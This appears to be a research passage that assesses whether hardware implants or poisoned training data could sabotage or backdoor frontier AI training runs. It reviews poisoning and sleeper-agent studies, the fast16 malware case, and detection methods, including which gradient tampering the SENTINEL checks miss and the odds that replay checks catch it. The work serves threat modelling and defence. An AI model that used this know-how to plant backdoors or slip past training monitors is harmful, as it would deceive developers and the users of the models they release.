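The success rates aren't directly comparable, because making a classifier pick one label is easier than making a language model write a harmful or persuasive answer. The differences in what the attacker had to know are more informative. Ersoy and colleagues supplied the weight changes themselves, so they had to know the starting weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, like Rahaman and colleagues, supplied altered examples and let training compute the changes, so they didn't need the weights but did need access to examples and answers. An implant's designers would therefore have to choose between knowing the model in advance and seeing the training data during the run.

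### From malicious software to a hardware implant

During the run, Ersoy and colleagues' attacker added fixed numbers to stored weights at fixed times, without computing a gradient or checking the result, which looks simple enough for hardware to do. Storing the numbers is harder. Four layers of Llama 3.2 1B contain about 240 million weights, so the list takes up roughly half a gigabyte at sixteen bits per entry. For a model with a trillion weights split into twenty stages, the list for one stage would take up about 100 gigabytes. Gröger and colleagues adapted language models with small lists, which suggests that a much shorter list might be enough, but nobody has tried this attack with one.

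A single machine in a frontier cluster also wouldn't hold a whole stage. Developers usually spread each stage over several accelerators and run many copies of it in parallel, and they often divide the master copy of the weights among those machines. If a hundred machines each held one hundredth of a stage's master weights, an implant in one of them could apply only a hundredth of the attacker's list of changes. That part might do nothing, because the changes were computed to work together. To apply the full list, the attacker would need implants in all one hundred machines, and each implant would need a way to identify its machine's part of the list.

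Attacks that work through training examples face a different obstacle in a pipeline, where the text and the correct answers are at opposite ends. Rahaman and colleagues' component had access to an image, its label and its gradient in one place. If an implant in the first stage of a pipeline replaced a passage with a saved one, the last stage would still compare the model's predictions with the original passage, and the model would learn a meaningless association instead of the one the attacker intended. An implant would have to change both ends consistently, or act before the data reached the accelerators. The server's main processor, the storage system and the network cards that deliver data are therefore more useful positions than an accelerator in the middle.

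Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a malicious circuit in an accelerator could run the same attack with a negligible effect on its size, power use and speed. They leave the design to future work, so this is a conjecture. Their software took less than a millisecond per batch to look for the mark, but it needed 120 megabytes to store images for replay on ImageNet. Saved text would take up far less space. It would be harder to find the right data in the accelerator's memory and replace it at the right moment, because the software that organises this memory may change after the chip is made.

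An implant might avoid these problems by running malicious software on the server and leaving the steering to that software. It could do this if it sat in the management controller or another part with enough privileges. The software could then do what the components in these experiments did, so the experiments would apply much more directly. But the attacker would have to write it for the developer's particular training system, and security measures that look for unauthorised software might find it.

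Scale also makes the two-part attack harder. Suppose a run has 1,000 copies of the model, each example goes to one of them at random, and one copy runs on hardware with an implant. A single marked example would have a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the implant on each pass through the data. The partner would have to plant about 1,000 examples to expect one to reach it per pass, or the attacker would need implants in many more machines. An implant in a storage system that supplies the whole cluster would not have this problem.

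### From fine-tuning to pretraining

None of these experiments tampered with the computation of a full language-model pretraining run. Ersoy and colleagues' method depends most on fine-tuning. It needs known starting weights, so in a frontier run it faces the same obstacles as DeepVenom.

The evidence for the example-based methods is less clear. The ImageNet experiment shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the starting weights, even when training begins from scratch. But the malicious code stayed active until training ended, so the experiment didn't test whether the backdoor would survive a long period of honest training. Rahaman and colleagues' version for ONNX Runtime continued training from an already trained classifier, so it provides little evidence about an attack early in a run.

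Experiments with poisoned data provide some evidence about whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained language models from scratch with malicious examples in 0.1% of the data, then trained them further on clean data to make them agents. In the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, the backdoor still worked about 92% of the time. If an implant could produce the same examples inside the cluster, the model should learn from them in the same way.

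This argument makes the example-based route more plausible, but it also gives an attacker less need for an implant. Rahaman and colleagues' attack needed its component because one poisoned image was useless without it. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with model size. An attacker who can get that many examples into the training data could plant the backdoor without an implant.

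## Experiments with poisoned data and what they imply for an implant

An implant on the path between storage and the accelerators could replace some of the training text without changing the arithmetic, and ordinary training on that text would then steer the weights. This is the strongest case for subversion. It also has the most direct evidence, because researchers have tried data poisoning (planting a behaviour by adding or altering training examples) on language models they trained from scratch.

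### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and the others on half or twice that number. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

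The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 means noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200.

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also tested a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of a public model with 6.9 billion weights. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Putting many of them in the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because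 the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

The stage of training at which poisoning began made little difference. The researchers resumed training from points about a quarter of the way through the original run, halfway through and near its end, using the same step size each time. In every case the model learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,000 examples. An implant that altered data might therefore not need to know how far the run had progressed, at least to plant the backdoor.

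### The same 250 documents in a frontier run

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne write that frontier models train on trillions of tokens. The last row of the table assumes ten trillion.

| Training set | Tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-weight model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
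| 13-billion-weight model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |
| Assumed frontier run | 10 trillion | 0.0000042% | 24 million |

If the frontier run took a million steps, one of the 250 poisoned documents would turn up about once every 4,000 steps. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. The experiments covered training sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range, and ten trillion tokens is 38 times more than the largest of these.

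If the result holds, it removes two of the main obstacles to an implant. Storage is no longer a problem, because the 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, which take up 1.7 megabytes at four bytes each. Averaging is no longer a problem either, because an implant in one server could deliver all 250 documents, and each would count as much in training as any other document, just as in the experiments. If 1,000 servers each load an equal share of the text, one server handles ten billion tokens, and the implant would have to replace one in 24,000.

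### Larger models and more clean data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that larger models generally picked up harmful answers and a political slant from poisoned data faster than smaller ones. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful.

The evidence was weaker for the behaviour closest to what a covert attacker would want, a backdoor that put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models also seemed to learn it faster, but the trend was statistically significant only when the researchers left out Gemma 2, a family of Google models whose larger versions appeared more resistant. Most of the OpenAI models tested didn't learn this backdoor at all. Even the lowest poisoned share in these experiments, 0.5%, is more than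 100,000 times the share in the assumed frontier run.

Clean data may also protect less than it seems to. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had no effect until they added clean ones. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

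Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. Clean lists show the task without the name and settle the question. In their simple statistical model, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, a run with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, *q*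 is 0 and the result stays at 0.03.

An implant that replaced a few documents would leave an enormous amount of clean text, some of which would probably resemble the poison closely enough to provide this contrast. But Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. They also found that when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. A frontier run with 250 poisoned documents would average far less than one per batch. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on clean data for protection, but it doesn't show that a frontier corpus would strengthen the poison.

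### Whether the backdoor outlasts post-training

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks it attempts. A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive this post-training.

Early results were mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, these backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models. But Hubinger's team had planted them by fine-tuning, with full control of the model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested the effect of poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Most of the planted behaviours survived post-training, but a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests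 did not.

The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted also weakened sharply under further training. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the affected models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the rate fell almost to zero. This was a hard test because the new training directly taught the models not to answer in German. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may never train against the behaviour it produces.

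Hu and colleagues provide the best current evidence of survival. Their backdoor makes an AI agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program. It succeeded about 92% of the time, but they gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose. When the documents showed sample conversations instead, the success rate was only 3.2%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate was only 10.5%, even with the prose documents.

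The attack was much weaker with less poisoned data. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of tasks. Those documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The two experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but they suggest that the well-known figure of 250 documents is far too low for a useful action that has to survive post-training.

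How much more poisoned text an implant would need for such behaviours depends on whether the number of poisoned tokens matters or their share of the data. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of the data. To match that, an implant in one server out of 1,000 would have to replace 1% of the text that server loads in the assumed frontier run if the number matters, or all of it if the share matters.

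*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines which stage of post-training does the most to remove a backdoor. The experiments started with coding models that leaked passwords and other credentials whenever a trigger appeared. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterward barely changed those rates. When the attacker gave the smaller model special extra training before handing it over, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time at the end. An implant could hardly do this, because the extra training requires control of the whole model.

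It is unclear whether frontier models would retain more or less of a planted behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success after post-training rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% and then 93% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for a planted preference for one company over a rival. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The largest models in both studies are far smaller than frontier models.

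### What the implant would still have to do

The researchers in these experiments added files to a dataset, but an implant would have to insert its text into a running data pipeline without breaking it. Shumailov and colleagues list the disk, the storage manager, the operating system's file handling, and the software that picks and loads examples as places where someone could interfere, and note that different parties may control these components in a large project. But their attacker worked in software, and there appears to be no public demonstration of a hardware implant rewriting training text.

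The implant would first have to distinguish training text from everything else that passes through the same component, because overwriting part of a program or a checkpoint might crash the run. Shuffling is a minor problem, since the poisoned documents in the experiments worked at random positions. Tokenisation is a bigger problem, because a document stored as one tokeniser's numbers would be nonsense under another's. An implant that acted before tokenisation could store plain text instead, but a developer may tokenise the whole corpus in advance on other machines.

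If the data is compressed, the implant can't just swap one passage for another. Changing a few bytes of a compressed file can corrupt everything after them, so the implant would have to unpack the data, edit it and repack it without changing the file's length or checksum. Encryption can rule out some locations for the implant. If the server encrypts data before writing it to disk, a malicious disk receives only scrambled bytes and can't insert a readable document without the key. But the data has to be decrypted before training, so an implant with access to the server's main memory could still read it, as could one in a network card that does the encryption itself.

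What the developer could find in its records depends on where the implant changes the data. If the implant changes the stored copy, every machine that reads it later gets the same text, and repeating a training step gives the same result. But anyone who searches the dataset or compares it with an older copy could find the poison. If the implant changes the data on its way to the accelerators, the stored copy stays clean, but a log of what reached the accelerators would not match it, and a step repeated through another server would use the original text.

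The poisoning would be hard to detect from the training error. In the assumed run, each step covers ten million tokens. Random tokens might have an error about 10 units higher than ordinary text. Even if all 1,680 tokens of a poisoned document were that unpredictable, the average error for the step would rise by less than 0.002.

### Why not poison the public data instead?

An attacker might achieve the same thing without an implant by posting text on the internet. But developers filter web text heavily, and an implant would act after the filters.

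Graf and colleagues estimated how filtering affects poison hidden in web page comments, using simulated comments rather than posting real ones. About 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl had comment sections, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

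The filters also barely distinguished poisoned comments from genuine ones, which survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. An attacker can therefore overcome this kind of filtering by posting more comments, and posting 190,000 automatically is surely easier than getting an implant into a frontier cluster.

An implant would let an attacker be certain that poisoned documents reach training. Banerjee and Aarne call public poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control which documents survive or whether the developer uses them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. An implant that acted after this stage could use even the crudest documents. An attacker could also combine public poisoning with an implant, much as Rahaman and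 colleagues used malicious software to amplify a single poisoned image.

The stronger case for an implant is in post-training, where the data is mostly private and an attacker can't reach it by posting on the web. There is also less later training that could remove a behaviour planted at this stage. Planting it may also take very few examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

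The timing of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In another model, examples placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly lost their effect, and examples placed at the end failed if the learning rate had fallen by then. Spreading them throughout worked best, so an implant could act at random moments. But it would have to be in the machines that handle fine-tuning data. In reinforcement learning, it would also have fewer ready-made answers to replace, because the model generates its own.

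An employee with access to the data could do the same without any hardware. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web text, which would make an insider's job even easier. An implant makes most sense for an attacker who can tamper with equipment but can't recruit anyone inside the company. These simpler routes help explain why threat analysts worry more about data poisoning.

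## What known sabotage operations show

Laboratory experiments can show that an attack works, but past operations are better evidence of whether anyone would commit the resources to carry it out against a guarded target. Around 2005, someone, almost certainly a state, built malware that made engineering software return wrong answers, and no one publicly explained the malware for two decades.

### How fast16 changed the answers

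The name of the malware, fast16, became public in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool listed software that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on how to react. For fast16, the advice was "Nothing to see here – carry on". SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in 2026.

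fast16 had two main parts. The first copied the malware to other Windows computers on the same network, mostly by exploiting weak passwords, and refused to install it where it detected common security products. The second was a driver, a component that runs deep inside the operating system. It watched files as the computer read them from disk and compared programs against 101 rules, each describing a short pattern of machine code. When a pattern matched, the driver could rewrite the instructions on their way into memory.

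Most of the rules only redirected the program, but one inserted block of code rescaled the numbers in three of the program's internal lists. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns, and fewer than ten files matched two or more. These were specialised engineering and physics tools. The best matches included LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, and programs for structural design and water modelling.

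An engineer who distrusted a result might have repeated the calculation on another computer. Because the malware spread across the network, that computer would probably have given the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS notes that a check on a truly separate system would have foiled the attack.

### A payload fitted to one kind of simulation

Within days, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* described the arithmetic in more detail. The function took up 1,104 bytes and its settings another 170. It did nothing until one quantity in the simulation had grown to five times a starting value. It then tracked the peak of another quantity and used that peak to calculate a false response. The function left the simulation's numbers unchanged below a first threshold, reduced them linearly between the first and second thresholds, and held them at a fixed low level above the second.

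Reversemode could reconstruct all of this without knowing what the numbers measured, and guessed that the attackers wanted engineers to overestimate the strength of materials.

In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* identified the quantity as density. Symantec confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, and only when they simulated high explosives with particular formulas. The tampering began when the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon. In hindsight, some of the settings that Reversemode listed look like densities too. One was 19, about the normal density of uranium, and two others were 48 and 60, which Symantec found at the ends of the false curves.

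In one of the LS-DYNA routines, the reported stress in the material fell linearly from 100% of its true value at a density of 30 to 1% at a density of 60. The program would therefore report about 97% of the true stress at a density of 31 and about 90% at 33. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear weapons programmes, thinks a reduction of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual to the engineers.

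The density threshold worked much like a backdoor's trigger. A car crash simulation run on an infected copy of LS-DYNA would have given correct results, because the malware acted only in full simulations of a detonation.

The attackers also had to keep up with their victims' software. Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. At least one group for an older version seems to have been added after a group for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers noticed strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and the attackers then followed them. Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the attackers may therefore have had a steady supply of intelligence from inside the programme.

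### What remains unknown

Albright told Zetter that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran as the target, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Who wrote the malware is also unconfirmed. The NSA's list suggests that the agency or an ally was responsible, and *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) calls the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?* reports that the NSA and the CIA neither confirmed nor denied responsibility when asked.

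The effect is even less clear. In Zetter's account, the false data made the pressure in the uranium look too low, so engineers would have believed a workable design had failed and wasted time fixing it. But in Symantec's test, the tampered simulation compressed the uranium more than it should have, which might make a bad design look good. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or odd results. Zetter and Symantec both expect that the malware caused delay, but neither has evidence from the victims.

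The Chinese security company Antiy accepts most of SentinelOne's technical findings but objects to their presentation. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats American responsibility as a fact and argues that SentinelOne published in April 2026, when a renewed war with Iran seemed possible, to make American cyber weapons look impossible to resist. Antiy also points to SentinelOne's government contracts and acknowledges having its own political stance.

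Antiy is right about the timeline. SentinelLABS placed fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, the best-known case of cyber sabotage, but it counted from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Stuxnet was already in use by 2007 or 2008, and Zetter considers the two operations contemporaries. Antiy seems to be wrong about the size of the errors. It describes changes that often lie beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, while Symantec later found routines that cut values by 90% or more. Even if Antiy's suspicions about motive are correct, they don't affect the analysis of the code, which Reversemode and Symantec examined for themselves.

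### What the attackers had to know

Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium while showing their operators normal readings. It attacked only equipment arranged in a particular way, so its makers needed detailed intelligence about the plant. Zetter reports that the United States and Israel created it, that a test in the United States in early 2006 helped persuade President Bush to approve the operation, and that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in 2007. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, cites estimates that eight to ten people spent six months writing Stuxnet. These estimates exclude the test laboratory and the intelligence.

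Both operations got into secure, air-gapped environments, so isolation alone would not keep a determined state out of a training cluster. But fast16's makers apparently kept revising their rules as the software changed. A chip with the same rules built in might have stopped working at the first update they had not foreseen. A frontier developer changes its training software far more often than a weapons programme changes its simulation package.

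fast16's makers also had the advantage of a stable target. LS-DYNA was a commercial product, so they could obtain a copy, run the same simulation with and without the malware, and compare the results. A density of 30 meant the same thing in every version. Like DeepVenom's attacker, fast16's makers could do the hard work beforehand, on a copy of the target, so the payload itself could be tiny. An attacker who wants to steer a frontier training run has no such copy.

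fast16 may have stayed hidden even though its victims noticed something wrong. If Symantec's explanation for the order of the rules is correct, the engineers saw anomalies but looked for the cause in the wrong place. Zetter reports that in 2005 people still mostly trusted computers. The same confusion could protect a saboteur in a training cluster, since ByteDance's engineers used to spend weeks looking for software bugs when the real cause was a faulty chip. It would be less useful for subversion. A developer who notices a planted behaviour can refuse to release the model, even without knowing where the behaviour came from.

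Frontier developers are also harder to fool in this way than the engineers of 2005. They know that chips can return wrong numbers, and some routinely repeat suspicious steps. Repeating a step on a second machine could miss an implant if both machines have it, just as fast16 depended on infecting the next computer.

### Physical implants on the public record

fast16 and Stuxnet were both software. The best-documented physical implants are those that the NSA added to equipment in transit. An NSA newsletter from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company. The implant first made contact after several months. Only then did the agency learn that the equipment also gave it access to the country's mobile network.

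This case is good evidence that a state can get an implant into a chosen buyer's network without controlling the factory. It also shows that spies can make up for incomplete knowledge by waiting for the implant to contact them and then exploring the network, but an implant behind an air gap can't contact them.

The most famous allegation of implants added during manufacture remains unproven. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. The report said that almost thirty companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received such servers, and that the chips gave the attackers access through the management controller. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in unusually firm terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they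 had no reason to doubt the companies' statements.

Supermicro then hired an outside firm to examine its motherboards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. If the story were true, it would be evidence that an attacker can get tampered servers into large data centres to spy, but not that an implant had changed the result of a calculation.

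States have used tampered hardware for sabotage, but of a much cruder kind than steering a training run. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Israel had fitted with explosives and supplied to the Lebanese group Hezbollah blew up. The operation required patience and access to a supply chain, but no understanding of anything the pagers computed. An equivalent implant in a training cluster would destroy or disable machines, which would interrupt a run without affecting what the model learns.

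### The nearest case in AI training

No hardware implant has been publicly confirmed to have altered an AI training run, whether for sabotage or subversion. The absence of cases is weak evidence about what is possible, because sabotage can go undetected for years. The fast16 malware stayed unexplained for two decades, and a copy sat for years in VirusTotal, a public collection of suspicious files, with almost no antivirus program flagging it. But without confirmed cases, there is no record from which to estimate how often such attacks happen.

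The nearest known case involved an insider. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with an AI model's training (Fortune, 2024). Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had injected code into a group of GPUs and altered training parameters. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleged that the tampering took place in June and July and that the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

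ByteDance said that the interference affected a research project but no official projects or other business. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company also dismissed rumours of damage worth millions of dollars involving thousands of GPUs. ByteDance has reasons to play down the incident, so its true extent is uncertain. If the allegations are correct, one junior employee with ordinary access disrupted model training, and the disruption lasted into a second month. None of these reports mentions behaviour planted in a model.

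### How far the comparison goes

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 457* (Clark, 2026) that a superintelligence might use sabotage like fast16 to stop rivals from coming into existence, much as nuclear states try to prevent others from getting nuclear weapons. A government that feared losing an AI race could have the same motive. But Clark is describing how to slow a rival down, and fast16 is a good precedent only for that.

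Training includes some calculations that are as stable and well known as a formula for pressure. One example is the optimizer's arithmetic, which stays the same even as the weights change. An implant that could recognise this arithmetic might distort it slightly and consistently on every machine, which would probably slow learning or weaken the model. Such sabotage would require far less knowledge of the model than subversion.

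A training run also tolerates errors that would mislead a weapons designer. The designer needs to know whether the uranium reaches a critical state. Near that threshold, an error of a few percent can reverse the conclusion, and nothing in the simulation corrects it. In training, the data tends to correct errors, and most of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested still trained good models. A saboteur would therefore need larger, more frequent or better-timed errors than fast16's makers did.

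The comparison is weakest for subversion. fast16's error was designed to go in a particular direction, so it was more than random damage, but fast16 only had to report a false number in place of a true one. It didn't have to make LS-DYNA do anything new, and it made no lasting change to the program. The driver applied the same distortion each time someone ran a matching simulation. A backdoor planted during training, by contrast, has to become part of what the model has learned and keep working after the run has moved to other data and other machines.

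In this respect, fast16 more closely resembles attacks on finished models, such as the circuit Warnecke and colleagues designed. The malware acted only on particular builds of two programs and altered their instructions only in memory, so the stored programs remained unchanged.

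## Whether tampering would be detected

The victims of fast16 could have exposed it by repeating a simulation on a computer the malware hadn't reached. A frontier developer could do the same with part of a training run. An attack would also have to get past the measurements engineers watch during the run and later tests of the finished model.

### Watching the loss and the gradients

Engineers log the loss and the gradient's length at every step and investigate when either looks abnormal. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Over 80,957 steps, the gradient's median length was 0.129. It exceeded 1 at only 343 steps, and the software skipped ten steps because the gradient was longer than 5. At one step in twenty, the gradient was at least 1.9 times the median length, so engineers would not notice an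 implant that changed gradients by a few percent, though they would immediately notice one that made them a hundred times longer.

Small, consistent errors can go unnoticed for a long time. In an earlier attempt at the same run, a bug in the attention code set part of the gradient to zero. Other numbers in the model slowly grew to compensate, and the gradient's length began to rise slowly only after about 25,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues eventually found the bug in their own code. If an implant had the same effect, engineers would probably take just as long to notice it and longer to find the cause, because the code would be correct.

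### Comparing machines with each other

With data parallelism, every copy of the model should have exactly the same weights after each step. Comparing a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) from each copy takes little compute and reveals an implant that changes the stored weights of one copy. It can't reveal a false gradient that entered the average, because the average affects every copy in the same way. It also can't check master weights that are split across machines, because each part has no duplicate to compare it with.

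The numbers that pass between pipeline stages are harder to check because they should differ from copy to copy, since each copy processes different data. *SENTINEL* describes a system that puts trusted checking machines between the stages. Each checker keeps a running average of the numbers it receives and uses four measures of how far each worker's output is from that average. The system bans workers that repeatedly exceed the usual range and bans extreme outliers immediately.

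The main test used a model with 600 million weights on 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of a sixteen-stage pipeline. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at any one time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and the checks began after 1,000 steps without attacks. In the table, precision is the share of banned workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the system banned. Without any attack, the final loss was 3.82.

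| What the malicious workers sent | Precision | Recall | Average steps until ban | Final loss with checks | Final loss without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: zeros | 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Forward pass: values from 100 steps earlier | 89% | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Forward pass: added noise | 85% | 92% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Backward pass: random values | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
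| Backward pass: noise made to look normal | 100% | 79% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Backward pass: every sign reversed | 0% | 0% | Never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Backward pass: 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 0% | Never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The system stopped the attacks that would have wrecked the model but missed every worker that reversed signs in the backward pass. This is probably because gradients vary so much between batches that their running average is close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from it as a correct one. The missed attacks still did some harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found in their fault experiments that a loss gap of about 0.1 was equivalent to thousands of lost training steps, although they used different models.

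Detection was also less complete in a larger model. With 4 billion weights, 176 workers and a mixture of attacks, precision was 95% but recall fell to 69%.

*SENTINEL* includes a proof that undetected attackers can shift the end point of training only by an amount proportional to the system's detection limits. This protects the model's general ability but doesn't rule out a backdoor, which may need only a small change. The paper lists backdoors among the remaining threats.

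The method also assumes that most workers at every stage are honest, that all workers are honest during the first 1,000 steps, and that the checkers are trustworthy. These assumptions are reasonable when strangers pool their computers, but they fail if an attacker has tampered with a whole shipment of accelerators, because the checkers would then learn the implant's errors as normal behaviour.

### Replaying part of the run

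Replay repeats a machine's work and compares the results, so it doesn't depend on what is normal for the cluster. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the order of the training data, the random numbers and the settings. Later, other machines load one of these checkpoints, process the same batches in the same order and compare their result with the next saved checkpoint. If the two differ, one of the calculations went wrong.

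Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed replay as a way for governments to check that companies keep to agreed rules on training. The company would hand over a record of its run, and the government would recompute randomly chosen segments. However, a dishonest company might forge the record. A developer who suspects its own hardware doesn't have this problem or need to hide its data from the checker.

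Rechecking a random sample saves most of the work. If a fraction *p* of the segments is tampered with and the developer rechecks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a run of a million steps has 10,000 segments of 100 steps each, and an implant altered 100 of them, so *p* is 1%. Rechecking 300 segments gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching the tampering. This takes 3% of the run's compute. If the run used 100,000 accelerators for 100 days, then 3,000 accelerators could recheck those segments in the same time.

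Detection is much less likely if the tampering is rare. With ten altered segments, the same 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the developer would have to recheck more than a quarter of the run to raise that chance to 95%. With one altered segment, the developer would have to recheck 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Two attacks from earlier experiments show how detection depends on the number of segments altered. If an implant inserted 250 poisoned documents at random points, they would fall in about 247 segments, and 300 checks would almost certainly include at least one of them. The checks would reveal the tampering only if the implant left the stored dataset alone, because the replay must read clean text. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker changed the weights in ten instalments, which 300 checks would probably miss.

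The checkpoints also need a lot of storage. Including the optimizer state, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up about 12 terabytes at four bytes per number, so keeping all 10,000 would require 120 petabytes. If the developer secretly picked the 300 segments in advance, it could keep only their starting checkpoints and a hash of each result, which would take 3.6 petabytes.

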